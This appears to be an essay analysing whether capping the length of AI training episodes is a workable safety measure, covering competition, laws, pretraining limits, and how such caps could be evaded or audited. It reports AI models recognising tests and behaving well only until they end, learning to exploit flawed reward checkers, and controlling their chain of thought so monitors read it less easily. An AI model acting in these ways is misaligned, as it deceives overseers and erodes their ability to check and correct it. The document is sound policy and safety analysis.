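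A cap on training horizons may put a developer at the least disadvantage in open-ended research, because nobody has a good reward to train on there. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), RL is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a research direction. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The developers of these models were free to train them on long episodes.

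That holds for the judgement in research, but research also involves a lot of routine work, and a developer that can delegate it to AI gets its next model sooner. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September, describes a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) discusses METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before (range 1.3 to 3 times). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing the research.

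In the extreme case, a restricted developer would get none of that acceleration. After a year it would have made the progress its rival made in six months, or four to nine months across METR's range, and the gap would keep widening. In practice the gap would be smaller, because the acceleration has other causes too, short-task agents can do part of the work, and the developer might be able to buy the use of a rival's agents. Still, a slower rate of improvement is much harder for a company to survive than a fixed loss of a few points on a benchmark, which it can tolerate for years.

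### Customers, rivals and the temptation to convert

People who delegate work to an AI model are paying to save their own time. In the earlier example of a 500-hour project, directing half-hour tasks took a supervisor 125 hours more than directing four-hour ones. If her time costs $100 an hour, the extra supervision costs $12,500. A restricted developer that charged nothing for its model could therefore still lose the job to a rival that charged $10,000.

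OpenAI's researchers show that people will use agents heavily when they can. The median researcher there used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, according to OpenAI, and Udinmwen puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, so this isn't quite evidence of willingness to pay. But $2,400 a day is about $600,000 over a working year, and a company is unlikely to let its staff spend that much on help with short questions alone.

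A developer that restricted training horizons would still have customers. Plenty of demand is for answers, small fixes and short tasks, which the restriction would affect little. A hospital or bank that has to review every step anyway gains less from a model that can work unsupervised for a day. Such buyers might pay extra for a model whose training gave it less reason to plan around its overseers, if someone could show that the training made a difference. These customers could support a decent business but probably not a lead at the frontier, which requires enough income to pay for the next model.

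Companies sometimes give up speed for safety. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and the security of its model weights, according to 机器之心. At METR's rate, time horizons grow by about 30% in six weeks. An open-ended cap on training horizons would be a much larger sacrifice, especially for a company whose rivals haven't agreed to one.

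A cap on training horizons would also be easy to abandon. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher associated with process-based supervision, agrees that training on short horizons makes a model worse at complex skills that people can judge only over a long period. But he points out that a model trained on many short pieces of data still learns how the world works over longer periods. He therefore expects developers could quickly fine-tune a smart model to pursue long-horizon goals. He thinks most planning is short-horizon thinking applied to a long-horizon question, but leaves open whether forming new concepts or understanding a field in depth takes something more.

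The imitation experiments fit Christiano's expectation fairly well, since TerminalHorizon needed fewer than 3,000 records to make a model more persistent and better at long tasks. It is less clear whether such brief training supplies the judgement that his exception covers.

This lowers the financial risk of capping episode length. A company could keep to short episodes while the competitive disadvantage was bearable, then drop the cap and quickly recover much of the lost ground. But it also seriously weakens the cap as a safety measure, because the developer's successors or a thief could convert the model to long-horizon work. If the weights are public, any customer with a few thousand records could do the same.

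### Agreements and laws

If every developer were under the same cap, none would lose customers by keeping to it. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, a 2024 paper in *Science* by Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues, proposes a legal ban on building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, meaning systems that choose between plans according to how well each is expected to serve a goal over a long period. The paper argues that testing can't establish that such an agent is safe, because an agent that can recognise a test has reason to behave well until it is over. It also proposes that governments strictly control the resources needed to build one.

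The proposed ban applies to a kind of agent rather than to the length of training episodes. It would presumably cover a model trained on short tasks once somebody converted it into a capable long-term planner, which a cap on the original training would miss. But it might not cover an agent that works all day under MONA, receiving approval for each step but no reward for the outcome. That would depend on whether regulators counted the overseer's foresight as the agent's own.

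A law restricting training horizons needs a rule for which developers it covers. California's and New York's laws on frontier AI use a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. A horizon law that used the 10²⁶ threshold could miss some of the most capable agents.

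The debate in late 2026 has been about a different kind of limit, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, which Pachocki suggested that companies adopt in common. As Kaplan describes the idea, each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. This would restrict pretraining, whereas a horizon cap restricts reinforcement learning.

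Kaplan warns that this could make matters worse. If companies can't improve their base models, he expects them to apply very heavy RL to smaller, cheaper ones, perhaps even adding ordinary next-token prediction to the RL stage to get around the limit. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), he also worries that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

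Kaplan's evidence that heavier RL would be riskier comes in two parts. The first is a set of scores from automated tests for misaligned behaviour, in which lower is better. Anthropic put four models of different sizes through later training at about the same time:

| Model, from smallest to largest base | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
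| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

He takes this as a sign that stronger base models generalise better from alignment training. He also calls it preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely of the four to notice it was being tested, which may have improved its behaviour. The comparison varies the base model rather than the amount of RL, so it can't show that more RL makes a given model worse.

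Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and a flaw in the reward of even one can teach a model to chase scores, a habit that heavier training strengthens. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. This risk isn't specific to long episodes, since an agent can learn to exploit a flawed checker in twenty tool calls. A developer that tried to make up for a horizon cap with far more short-episode RL would face the same risk.

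A horizon cap would more likely push developers towards larger base models. That could help alignment if Kaplan interprets his scores correctly, but it could also weaken oversight, because models with lower loss can do more without writing their reasoning down. 机器之心 notes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought somewhat harder to read, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its own. Kaplan answers that monitor models will improve along with the models they watch. He thinks it would be more dangerous to cap pretraining and leave RL unrestricted.

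In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support a limit on pre-training loss but think other measures would be better. They find it plausible that later training alone could turn existing base models into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a limit on loss would need to be combined with a limit on later training. A cap on training horizons is one candidate, though they don't propose it.

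Their other main concern is overhang, meaning progress that builds up unused while a limit is in force. Under a horizon cap, developers could keep collecting long tasks, building sandboxes and improving their algorithms. If the cap lapsed or one company broke it, long-horizon ability could arrive very quickly. Larsen and colleagues observe that almost every way of slowing AI has this problem, and that the delay is still worthwhile unless the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained. With a horizon cap, the burst could be especially sudden if Christiano is right that a capable model needs little further training.

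### Defining and checking a limit on episodes

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set out some tests for any rule of this kind. Restricting the activity should slow AI progress substantially. The definition should still cover work that companies rename or rearrange to avoid it, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. They would also rather restrict some harmless work than leave important work unrestricted.

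A simple cap on tokens or tool calls per episode fails the second test, because developers can join short episodes into long ones. There are at least four ways to do it:

- Summaries link several context windows under a single final reward, as in Cursor's Composer. This is one long episode, whatever the developer calls it.
- Each segment earns only its own reward but starts from a summary, as in Reasoning Cache, so the model practises the late stages of a long job.
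- A critic trained on the results of complete projects scores each short segment, which carries the outcome back to early steps.
- The main agent makes ten tool calls, and each call starts another agent that makes a thousand.

A usable rule would probably need two limits. The first would cap how many actions a reward can influence, directly or through a trained scorer. The second would cap how much earlier work a segment can start from, including everything other agents did for it. Composer and the critic would exceed the first limit. Reasoning Cache would meet the first but exceed the second, so regulators would have to decide whether to allow it. A regulator mainly worried about models learning to scheme for a distant reward might allow it, but one worried about the capability itself would not.

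An auditor with access to the training code could easily check part of the first limit by taking a recorded episode, changing the final reward from 1 to 0, and recomputing the update. The final reward affects the training of every action whose update changes. The critic would pass this test, though, because the outcomes have already shaped its scores, so the auditor would also have to check what the critic was trained on.

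*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a system of records that would help with this, although its purpose is to measure how much computing power a company spends on improving its models. The company would log every job on its chips. For internal use of a model, including generating attempts for RL, the log would show the model, the time and the tokens, usually with a transcript and a note of whether the output feeds into training. For research jobs, it would show the code, the data and any other jobs or agents the job started. An outside auditor would check the company's figures and could use the recorded links between jobs to reassemble a chain of segments or a family of agents into one episode.

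Dean and Larsen concede that their basic version wouldn't withstand a company determined to cheat, but they argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6% of computing power even then. That may be good enough for their purpose, since a company that hides 6% of its compute can't speed up its research very much. The same error would be a bigger problem for a horizon limit. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use little compute as negligible, but converting a short-horizon model to a long-horizon one might take only a few thousand records and a brief training run, which would fit easily within that 6%.
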